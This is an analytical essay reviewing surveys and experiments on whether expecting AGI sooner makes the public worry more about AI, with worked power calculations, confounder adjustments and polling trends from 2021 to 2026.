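Reliability is roughly how well people's answers would match if they answered again, from 0 for noise to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the true correlation between expecting AGI sooner and worrying more is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.4 for dates and 0.7 for worry. The observed correlation would then be about 0.16. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone seldom produces a correlation above 0.06, so the survey should detect the link. If it found nothing, either the true link would have to be weak or the date answers would have to be almost all noise.

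In the Swedish survey, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people for dates but not about worry. People who expected human-level AI early also tended to expect both benefits and harms early. Dates for AI that does all jobs correlated at 0.57 with dates for much better living standards and at 0.43 with dates for medical breakthroughs. The correlations were similar or lower for damage to democracy (0.44) and mass unemployment (0.41). Only dates for uncontrollable superintelligence correlated more strongly, at 0.70. At most about 270 people gave a date for AI that does all jobs, so small differences between these figures mean little.

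People who expect human-level AI soon therefore tend to expect its benefits soon as well. Someone who changes her forecast from 2045 to 2035 may also expect cures and prosperity earlier, so she won't necessarily feel worse about AI overall.

### What went with worry in April 2023

The closest published study of worry and beliefs about AI in the same people is a poll from 14 April 2023. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports this survey of 2,444 American adults, conducted for the research group Rethink Priorities. Elsey and Moss recruited participants on Prolific without mentioning AI in the invitation, then used a statistical model to adjust the results to match the US population.

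| Topic | Estimated share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% call it at least moderately likely |
| Human extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% call it at least moderately likely |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 67% call it at least moderately likely, 15% not at all likely |
| Likeliest cause of human extinction | 42% choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic, 4% AI |
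| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | 72% worry little or not at all, 28% a fair amount or more |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% expect more good than harm, 31% more harm than good |
| Pause on some AI research | 51% support it, 25% oppose it |
| Federal regulation of AI, like that of medicines | 70% support it, 21% oppose it |

AI ranked last among the five specific causes of extinction listed, below even an asteroid impact. The first three rows imply that at least 45% of Americans thought AI might well overtake people but didn't think extinction was even moderately likely within 50 years. An earlier date for superhuman AI wouldn't obviously give them a reason to fear extinction.

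Elsey and Moss then estimated how strongly each belief was linked to worry, controlling for the other beliefs and for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. Expecting more harm than good had by far the strongest link. Expecting extinction within 50 years came next, and believing that AI would surpass human intelligence had the weakest link of the three.

They suggest that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may think about job loss more because they could do something about it. A less interesting possibility they raise is that the question about good and harm may measure how someone feels about AI in general, in which case we would expect the answers to go with worry.

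The weak result for superhuman AI is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Suppose a man comes to believe that AI will surpass people, concludes that it could wipe us out, and starts to worry. His belief about AI's intelligence caused the worry through his belief about extinction. A model that holds the extinction belief constant leaves out that effect and measures only any worry that the belief in superhuman AI causes in other ways.

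The poll also didn't ask when AI would surpass people, and its question about worry covered AI's negative effects on everyday life and society, not catastrophe. The two extinction questions come closest to asking about timing. The difference between them suggests that about 13% of adults saw a moderate or greater chance of extinction within 50 years but not within 10. If nearer dates bring more worry, the 9% who saw that chance within 10 years should have worried more than this 13%. The model used only the 50-year question, so it combines the two groups.

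The poll's differences by age and sex don't settle the matter either. Older people were more sceptical that AI would surpass humans and thought extinction less likely, which fits the hypothesis, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Women were more doubtful than men about superhuman AI, but more negative about its effects and more supportive of a pause.

### Forecasts about sentient AI

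Early dates and worry may both depend on how people think about machines. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) used 2,401 responses to the main AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023 to study what predicts people's forecasts about a world where sentient AI is widespread. Respondents estimated how far people would exploit such AI for labour, treat it cruelly or use it in research. They also estimated how important an issue its welfare would be, whether it would need advocates for its rights, and how important it would be to reduce its unhappiness.

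How much of a mind people saw in current AI, how readily they attributed human qualities to machines, and their political views each predicted all six forecasts. The models explained 12% to 40% of the variation in answers, with the lowest share for exploitation and the highest for advocacy.

Perceived threat mattered much less. The researchers measured it by how strongly people agreed that AI may harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. People who felt more threatened expected more cruelty towards AI, but the difference between the lowest and highest levels of threat was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also saw less need for advocates, but threat did not clearly predict the other four forecasts.

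None of the six forecasts is a date, so these results don't directly show whether worried people expect AI sooner. They do give some reason to doubt it, because if perceived threat barely affects what people expect to happen once sentient AI is common, it may also have little effect on when they expect sentient AI to arrive. People who saw more of a mind in current AI also felt slightly less threatened by AI, with a correlation of −0.15. If those people also think human-level AI is close, which seems likely, they would be a group that expects it sooner but worries less.

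### Groups that expect more and fear less

Comparisons between experts and the public mostly go against the hypothesis. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The table shows their answers alongside their dates for eight-hour software tasks.

| Group | Median date for eight-hour software tasks | Expect a positive overall effect | Expect people to get better at solving problems |
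|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% | 72.7% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% | 48.6% |

The earlier a group expected AGI, the larger the share of its members who thought AI would be good for the country. But 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same as the public's 66.7%.

People can view AI's overall effect positively and still worry about catastrophe. An expert who thinks AI will probably make the country richer and healthier, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone, could answer "somewhat positive" even though that risk is, by any normal standard, a reason to worry.

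*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) measures perceived risk more directly. In its survey, 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated statements about what AI will do in ten years, on scales where zero is neutral and 100 is the maximum. The experts thought AI was more likely to be able to optimise itself (58 against the public's 45) but saw less risk in it (30 against 43). The pattern was the same for AI that controls what and how we learn and for AI that understands emotions.

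AI researchers' expected dates for human-level AI moved closer between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues report that in both surveys a majority gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their fear of extinction may still have grown, since a researcher whose estimate rose from 6% to 15% would count toward the majority both times.

The pattern is similar across countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from the survey. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected products and services that use AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. Respondents in all four countries were also more excited than nervous about such products. North Americans and Europeans were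 generally more nervous and less excited.

Respondents could answer the Ipsos survey without thinking about AGI or catastrophe. A Malaysian who expects profound change by 2030 may be looking forward to better translation and medical care, so the survey is at best an indirect test of the hypothesis.

One comparison between groups supports the hypothesis. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience in AI, and 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". AI safety researchers agreed with that statement less than other academics did, averaging 1.86 compared with 3.18 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also agreed much less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (1.57 compared with 3.27).

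However, the statement combines distance and worry. Someone could disagree because they think AGI is near, or that even a distant AGI deserves attention. Since 77% of the sample thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements, so people may not have taken the first one very literally. In Field's other question about timing, people said when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it. Those who wanted it soon were more confident that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI.

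There were also only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. If the field attracts people who are both worried and expect AGI early, the two beliefs will occur together among safety researchers, whether or not they do in the general public.

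### Why groups don't settle what individuals think

Even a perfect comparison between countries could give the wrong answer about the people in them. Suppose two countries each have 100 people, all of whom think AGI will come.

| | Expect AGI soon | Worried among them | Expect AGI later | Worried among them | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 28% |
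| Country B | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 48 (60%) | 62% |

In both countries, people who expect AGI soon are 10 percentage points more likely to be worried, which fits the hypothesis. But people in country A, most of whom expect it soon, are much less worried than people in country B. Combining all 200 people into one sample therefore reverses the pattern, with 38% of those who say "soon" worried, compared with 52% of those who say "later".

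The reversal happens because the countries differ in something else that affects worry more than dates do. With real countries, that could be trust in government. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country in the survey. Experts and the public also differ in more than their dates, since experts know more about AI and many of them make a living from it.

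Averages for topics, like averages for countries, don't show how expectations and worry are related among individuals. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares people's ratings of 71 statements about AI and finds that how strongly people expect something barely correlates with how risky they think it is (0.15). Misuse by criminals ranked near the top for both, while self-driving cars were the most expected item but not among the three riskiest. The correlation is across topics, so someone who expects all 71 things unusually strongly could still be unusually worried.

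### Other things that affect both dates and worry

If someone tests the AIMS data and finds a correlation between expected dates and worry, a confounder (a third trait that affects both) could still be responsible. A confounder can also hide a real link. The directions below are plausible guesses.

| Trait | Expected date | Worry | Effect on the correlation between early dates and worry |
|---|---|---|---|
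| Enthusiasm for technology | Earlier | Lower | Hides a link |
| Trust in AI companies | Earlier, if people believe their forecasts | Lower | Hides a link |
| Seeing minds in machines | Earlier | Slightly lower | Hides a link |
| General anxiety | Earlier, if bad things feel close | Higher | Creates a link |
| Following news about AI | Earlier | Higher, when the news is alarming | Creates a link |

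With three correlations, we can estimate how much of the link would remain among people with the same level of a trait:

adjusted correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where r is the correlation between early dates and worry, a is the trait's correlation with early dates, and b is its correlation with worry. Suppose a survey finds no link at all, so r = 0, but enthusiasm for technology correlates at 0.4 with early dates and at −0.4 with worry. The adjusted correlation is then 0.16 / 0.84, or 0.19. Among equally enthusiastic people, those with earlier dates would worry more after all. General anxiety could do the opposite. If it correlated at 0.4 with both early dates and worry, it would produce a correlation of 0.16 between them without any direct link.

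Pauketat and colleagues found a small real example of a hidden link. Before any adjustment, perceived threat had almost no correlation with forecasts of cruelty towards AI (−0.01). A modest positive link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other traits, such as how much of a mind people saw in AI.

Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, and surveys about AI seldom ask how anxious people are in general. Adjusting for everything available can also mislead. Holding people's estimates of extinction risk constant, as in the model of the 2023 poll, would remove one of the main ways an early date could cause worry.

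Worry could also affect the dates people give. Someone who is frightened of AI may read more about it and remember the most alarming forecasts, and so give an early year when a pollster asks. They may also give an early date to show that they take the danger seriously. Other frightened people may give a later date because a distant threat is easier to live with, which would make a survey understate any effect of expected dates on worry.

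Asking the same people in spring and again in autumn would help establish whether the early dates or the worry came first. If expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, those who gave early dates in spring should be more worried by autumn than others who were equally worried in spring. If worry makes people expect AGI sooner, those who were most worried in spring should have moved their dates earlier by autumn. A panel like LEAP could test this by asking both questions in each survey. A frightening news story between the two surveys could still affect both answers, especially among people who follow AI closely, a problem that an experiment would avoid.

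## Whether telling people AI is near makes them worry more

In the main experiment that varied the date, Americans who read that AI would soon cause widespread job losses were generally no more worried than those who read that this would happen in 2060. This is evidence against the idea that nearer dates bring more worry, but it is weaker than it appears because the texts seem to have hardly changed people's expectations of when the job losses would come.

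### One warning with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Their texts gave one of three dates (2026, 2030 or 2060), the nearest of which was less than three years away. According to UC Merced's press release about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text said experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Everyone, including a control group that read no date, then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. They also said how confident they were in those estimates, how much they worried about job loss and which policies they supported.

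| Outcome | Effect of a nearer date | Effect of reading any of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about job loss | Generally no increase | Modest increase |
| Expected date of automation | No meaningful change | Perhaps somewhat sooner |
| Support for a universal basic income | Generally no increase | No change |
| Support for funding job retraining | Generally no increase | No change |
| Support for limits on automation | Generally no increase | No change |

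Neither the study's abstract nor the press release gives a figure for any of these effects, and their accounts of worry conflict. The release begins by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. According to the abstract, which UC Merced also published, shorter timelines generally didn't have this effect.

The abstract is more reliable than the release, which contradicts its own opening. Further down, the release reports that people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more worried than people who read a distant date, and that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly by itself. Whoever wrote the opening may have confused the effect of reading any warning with the effect of reading one that gives a nearer date.

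The 2060 result is odd if people were thinking about their own jobs. More than half of American adults in March 2024 were over 35, so they would be over 71 in 2060 and probably retired. Either people were worrying about their children and the country, or the year in the text had little effect on how they felt.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

A null result is only informative if the study would probably have found an effect had there been one. Statisticians call this probability the study's power, and 80% is the usual target. With four groups of equal size, Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each. If about half of people are worried, the smallest difference between two groups that a study will detect 80% of the time is

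2.8 × √( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 610 ) = 0.080

or 8 percentage points. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the gap between two groups typically strays by luck, and here it is about 2.9 points. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 above that for the study to succeed four times in five. (Menon and Zhang could have detected somewhat smaller effects if they measured worry on a fine scale or adjusted for people's other traits.)

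The same arithmetic may explain why only the 2060 text had a significant effect on its own. A single text had to raise worry by about 5.6 points to be significant, while the three texts pooled had to raise it by only 4.6, because the pooled group is three times as large. Suppose the 2026 and 2030 texts each raised worry by 5 points and the 2060 text raised it by 6. Only the 2060 text would have a significant effect on its own, and the pooled effect would also be significant, even though the date made almost no difference. The published results fit this pattern, so there may be nothing special about 2060.

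The study gave people a date to read, but the hypothesis is about the date they believe, so the expected effect on worry depends on how far people accept what they read. Suppose that expecting automation ten years sooner makes 5 more people in every 100 worried. The 2026 and 2060 texts are 34 years apart, so if everyone fully accepted the date they read, the share of people worried would differ by 17 percentage points between those two groups. If people moved only 6% of the way towards the date in the text, their expected dates would differ by about two years and the share worried would differ by 1 point.

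| How far readers move towards the date in the text | Gap in expected dates, 2026 and 2060 groups | Gap in worry, at 5 points per ten years | Chance that the study detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 years | 1 point | 6% |
| 29% | 10 years | 5 points | 42% |
| 50% | 17 years | 8.5 points | 84% |
| 100% | 34 years | 17 points | Nearly 100% |

A 6% chance is hardly better than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect at all.

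The top row is probably closest to what happened. According to the press release, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to occur. A study can't test the effect of a belief if its texts don't change that belief. If the texts moved expected dates by two years, worry would have had to rise by 40 points for every ten years nearer the date for the study to detect the effect reliably, which is a larger effect than anyone should have expected.

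The experiment is more informative about persuasion. A campaigner who hopes to alarm readers by showing them a near date wants to know how the message affects them, whether or not they believe it. The comparison is a fair test of that, and it seems to rule out a large effect from a single short text.

### Disbelief, early dates, and whether against when

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worked better because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Readers had some reason to doubt that AI would be able to replace teachers and nurses, among others, in less than three years, as the nearest forecast claimed. By June 2026, the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has retreated from his prediction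 that AI could erase half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has retreated from his prediction that most white-collar automation was 12 to 18 months away.

Disbelief would explain why the texts didn't change people's expected dates, but Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test the credibility of expert forecasts. If disbelief is the whole explanation, the results don't count against the hypothesis that nearer dates bring more worry, because people who came to believe in a near date might still worry more.

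Another possibility is that the near dates weren't news. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the typical American already thought human-level AI was five years away. To someone who expects it in 2028, a text that gives 2030 is mildly reassuring. Workers also seem to see the threat to their own jobs as close. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. At a constant yearly risk, that adds up to a 50% chance in about six years. (An average can be much higher than the typical answer, and Hartley and colleagues' data come from after Menon and Zhang's experiment.)

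The response to the 2060 text doesn't fit this explanation well. For people who expected human-level AI early, 2060 would have been a long postponement, and reading it should have calmed them if dates drive worry, but worry rose. The public's early dates for "human-level AI" may also be misleading here, since people expect much less of AI when pollsters name specific work. Many of Menon and Zhang's participants had probably never expected a machine to replace a nurse, so even 2060 could have alarmed them.

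The remaining possibility is that people worry about whether AI will take jobs and care little about when. All three texts contained the same bad news, so if that news caused the worry, each text should have raised it by about the same amount, which is roughly what the abstract describes.

Other evidence fits this explanation. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. Unlike Menon and Zhang's dates, this information changed how much taxation and how many government handouts the workers wanted. But it was also about the worker's own occupation, which may matter more than the difference between likelihood and timing, because a forecast about "a wide range of professions" is easier to ignore.

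Beliefs about whether jobs will disappear can change. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026, according to Fortune. Menon and Zhang call the public's expectations about automation "remarkably stable", but a year of news may shift them even if a paragraph in a survey doesn't. Their experiment questioned each person only once, so it couldn't have detected a gradual change.

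Of the three explanations, "whether, not when" accounts for most of the pattern, but the other two could also be true. For example, a reader could dismiss 2026 as hype and still become more inclined to think that AI will eventually take jobs.

The lack of any effect on policy views is less surprising. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Those experiments predate ChatGPT, so the pattern isn't a product of the recent hype.

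### Gloomier messages without a date

A much larger experiment varied the tone of the message but not its timing. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

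The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with the control group. In that group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
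| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The study had roughly 2,700 people in each treated group and 3,300 in the control group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 points in support for intervention. Menon and Zhang's groups were too small for that. A study of their size would detect an effect as large as the pessimistic statement's about two-thirds of the time, and one as large as the balanced statement's about three times in ten, so their null result on policy can't rule out effects like these. The statements were also more likely than a bare forecast to raise support, because the politician promised to act and may have given people the idea of intervention.

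One outcome comes close to measuring a timeline. Battiston and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to automation or AI in the next five years. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention and much more likely to mention job losses, but answers to this question did not differ significantly between the groups. They seem to have been concerned about workers in general. If so, a message can raise concern about AI without making people feel that the danger to themselves is nearer.

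The effects didn't last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their support for intervention. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. The participants had read their statement with unusual care, because they couldn't continue the survey until they had answered questions about it correctly. The effects of forecasts that people only skim in the news could therefore fade even faster, unless the news keeps repeating them.

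The petition results also suggest that concern may not lead to action. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention but did not make people significantly more willing to sign.

### The same question about climate change

Researchers have studied the link between perceived nearness and concern for longer with climate change than with AI. People who see climate change as distant in time, in place or in whom it affects tend to be less concerned. Attempts to motivate people by making it feel closer, such as showing them pictures of floods in their own region, have often had only modest effects, which depend on the audience and on how campaigners carry them out. Menon and Zhang connect their own results to wider research showing that making a risk feel nearer does not necessarily increase support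 for policies against it, according to UC Merced. One reason could be that concern makes people see a problem as close, in which case making it feel closer might not increase their concern. Climate campaigners also have an advantage over people who warn about AGI, because they can point to warming that has already happened, while a date for AGI is only a forecast.

### From lost jobs to catastrophe

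These experiments did not directly test how people would react to a nearer date for an AI catastrophe, and dates could matter more or less for a catastrophe than for job loss. A worker who has until 2060 can retrain, save or retire. If dates made little difference even for job loss, they might matter less for extinction, which no one can prepare for individually. On the other hand, a person who loses her job can find another, while an earlier catastrophe would take away years of her life, so she might take its date more seriously.

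The experiments that do concern catastrophe have mostly varied something other than when it might happen. Hoes and Gilardi varied whether people read about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Comparing harms such as extinction and job loss can show which affects people more, but not how people react when the same harm is expected sooner.

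Beliefs about the likelihood of catastrophe may be easier to change than beliefs about dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People less familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates more, which is consistent with learning. But people who attend a talk about extinction from AI are not typical, and their median beforehand was far above the 15% that Rethink Priorities found in an American poll. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Even at face value, the result concerns whether people think AI is dangerous and doesn't show when they expect that danger to arrive.

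A nearer date would probably alarm some people at most. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why people reject the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In about 23% of the explanations, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and in 8.8% they said that AI would stay under our control. People with those views have no obvious reason to care about the date. A nearer date might change the minds of those who said that AI wasn't a threat yet but might become one, many of whom added that other threats were more imminent.

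If such people are a minority, the average effect in an experiment on the whole public will be smaller than the effect on them. Suppose they make up a quarter of the population, and believing in a nearer date raises the share of them who are worried by 20 percentage points. The share of the whole public who are worried would then rise by only 5 points, and a study with 610 people in each group would fail to detect that rise more often than not.

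A direct test would describe the same catastrophe to everyone, with the same stated likelihood, and change only the year. The researchers would then ask people when they expect it, as well as how worried they are, and could estimate

worry per year of nearness = difference in worry ÷ difference in expected dates

This works only if the text affects worry solely by changing the date people expect. A text that predicts catastrophe next year may also sound more hysterical or make people think nobody can stop it in time, and either could change how worried they are.

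The main obstacle is getting people to believe the date. If a text made people expect the catastrophe ten years sooner, and worry rose by 5 points for every ten years, a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. If the text moved their expectations by only two years, the study would need about 39,000 in each group.

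## Whether AI catastrophe has come to feel nearer since 2022

Reading a paragraph in an experiment rarely changes people's expectations about when something will happen, but four years of news might. The main reason to think AI catastrophe has come to feel nearer is the jump in Pew's measure of concern between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. This evidence is indirect, because Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe or a date.

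### What would count as evidence

The argument is that people now expect an AI catastrophe at an earlier date than they used to. This is a stronger claim than saying a catastrophe feels nearer, which can happen just because time passes. Someone who has always expected one in 2035 was 12 years away from it in 2023 and is nine years away in 2026.

A question about "the next ten years" can't distinguish a change in people's expectations from the passage of time. In 2023 it covered the years up to 2033, and in 2026 it covers those up to 2036, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2035 would switch from "no" to "yes" without changing her mind. Pollsters could avoid this by asking about the same calendar year in every poll.

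They would also need to ask about a longer period, to tell whether people think a catastrophe is nearer or just more likely. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that 9% of people expected extinction from AI within 10 years and 22% within 50. Suppose a new poll found 18% and 44%. Twice as many people would expect extinction within 50 years, but about four in ten of them would still expect it within 10, so extinction would seem more likely but no nearer. If the new poll instead found 18% and 22%, that proportion would have doubled to about eight in ten, and extinction would seem nearer.

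No pollster appears to have repeated that pair of questions. In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% thought human extinction was likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium, but it asked about extinction from any cause, not specifically AI. The best-known polls since then have not specified a date. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* says the Yahoo poll of late 2025 was about whether AI will destroy humanity "one day", and Anadolu Agency's *Anket*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, uses the same phrase.

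Some warnings in the news that September included a time frame. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Pollsters could have asked the public about the same period.

Pollsters have repeated some dated questions about milder effects of AI.

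| What people expect | Period | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI products will profoundly change my daily life (Ipsos, about 30 countries) | Next 3–5 years | 60% in 2022, 66% in 2023, 66% in 2024, 67% in 2025 |
| AI is very likely to replace my current job (Ipsos) | Next 5 years | 11% in 2024, 11% in 2025 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | Next 10 years | 75% before 2025, 73% in 2025, 79% in 2026 |
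| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | Next 10 years | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs (Pew) | Next 20 years | 64% in 2024, 71% in 2026 |

Only the question about daily life goes back to 2022. The polling company Ipsos asked it, and Stanford HAI compiles the results. They are the best evidence that anything about AI came to feel closer around the time of ChatGPT's release. But the rise was only 6 points, the set of countries changed from year to year, and respondents may have been expecting a good change.

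### How worry has moved

Questions about worry have a longer record than questions about dates. Each row below follows one question.

| Series | Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in 2026 |
| Ipsos, about 30 countries | AI products and services make me nervous | 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024, 52% in 2025 |
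| Rethink Priorities, US | Worry a fair amount or more about AI's effects | 28% in April 2023, 41% in summer 2024, 44% in early 2025 |
| Gallup and Bentley University, US | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| YouGov, US | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 |

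Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern jumped once and then stayed within two points of its new level for three years. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, so most of the new "more concerned" group seem to have had mixed feelings before. Pew Research Center's survey documents (2026) show that the question introduced AI differently in 2021, so the safest comparison starts in December 2022. Ipsos recorded a similar jump and plateau.

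In the surveys by Rethink Priorities, worry kept rising for longer. The group measures the change using the "probability of superiority", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person from another. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. The figure for early 2025 was 59% when compared with April 2023, a modest but reliable increase. It was only 51% when compared with summer 2024, which is almost no change, and Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be levelling off.

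The two series without a plateau both fell and then rose. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes followed by a reversal, but young adults' attitudes began to worsen a year before that reversal. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If they make up a fifth of adults, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about 43% in 2023 to about 30% in 2025, then risen to about 37% in 2026. Older adults were therefore less negative in 2026 than in 2023, while young adults were much more negative.

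YouGov's series is the only one of the five about catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives the result for late 2024, when concern was 10 points below its starting level. That drop is too large to be chance. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The June poll had about 1,100 people, and if the March poll was similar in size, the rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

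By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending humanity, a split the national figure doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% three years later. If the two groups are about the same size, concern across both rose by about 9 points, entirely because of the increase among liberals.

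In March 2026, YouGov also found that 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). That result doesn't belong in the series, because someone worried only about nuclear weapons could have said yes.

The American series on extinction also starts too late to show a change since 2022, because YouGov first asked the question four months after ChatGPT's release. Britain has an earlier baseline. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival suddenly rose by 10 points in 2023. Respondents were choosing among threats, though, so AI could have risen partly because another threat seemed less urgent.

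### Do steadily nearer dates fit?

Worry fell on Gallup's measure between 2023 and 2025, and on YouGov's between April 2023 and the end of 2024. It should have risen every year if the dates people expected for human-level AI had moved steadily closer and nothing had offset the effect. Nobody has shown that the public came to expect later dates in those years, and the dates hardly moved in Public First's polls.

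The speed of Pew's jump poses a different problem. If, as a crude assumption, the share of people who are more concerned than excited rises in proportion to the weight people give a future harm, then going from 38% to 52% means that weight grew by a factor of 1.37. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the expected date of the harm would have to move about 11 years closer in under eight months. At 7.4%, the rate that the Maryland survey implied for lives saved in 25 years, it would have to move more than four years closer. The public's expected dates for human-level AI show no sign of a shift that large, although the surveys from before and after ChatGPT are too different to rule one out.

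The plateau that followed is also hard to explain with a fixed date. Pew's figure was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. Under the same assumption, it should have risen over that period as the date got closer, to about 57% at a 3% discount rate or 64% at 7.4%.

If the date people expect were always about five years away, worry that depends on nearness would stay the same, which would fit the plateau. This would be consistent with the idea that nearness drives worry, but it would contradict the claim that catastrophe has come to feel nearer.

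Defenders of the argument could say that something, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, offset the effect of nearer dates between 2023 and 2025, and they may be right. But if they attribute every fall in worry to familiarity and every rise to nearer dates, no trend in worry could count against the argument. To test it, researchers would have to measure expected dates and familiarity separately.

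The age pattern is a smaller difficulty. On Gallup's measure, young people became more negative and older people became less negative. This counts against the idea that people discount later harms because they expect to be dead by then. If they did, older people's worry should have risen most.

### Four other explanations

Other events since 2022 could have raised worry without changing anyone's timeline. They should have done so at different times, and for different harms.

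| Explanation | When worry should rise | Harms that should worry people more |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Within months, then level off | Most kinds, especially those people connect with chatbots |
| Warnings by researchers and company leaders | After each wave of warnings, then fade | Extinction and loss of control |
| Fear for jobs | When layoffs or hiring freezes seem close | Unemployment, especially among people starting work |
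| AI agents entering outside systems | After the first disclosures in July 2026 | AI acting on its own, and hacking |

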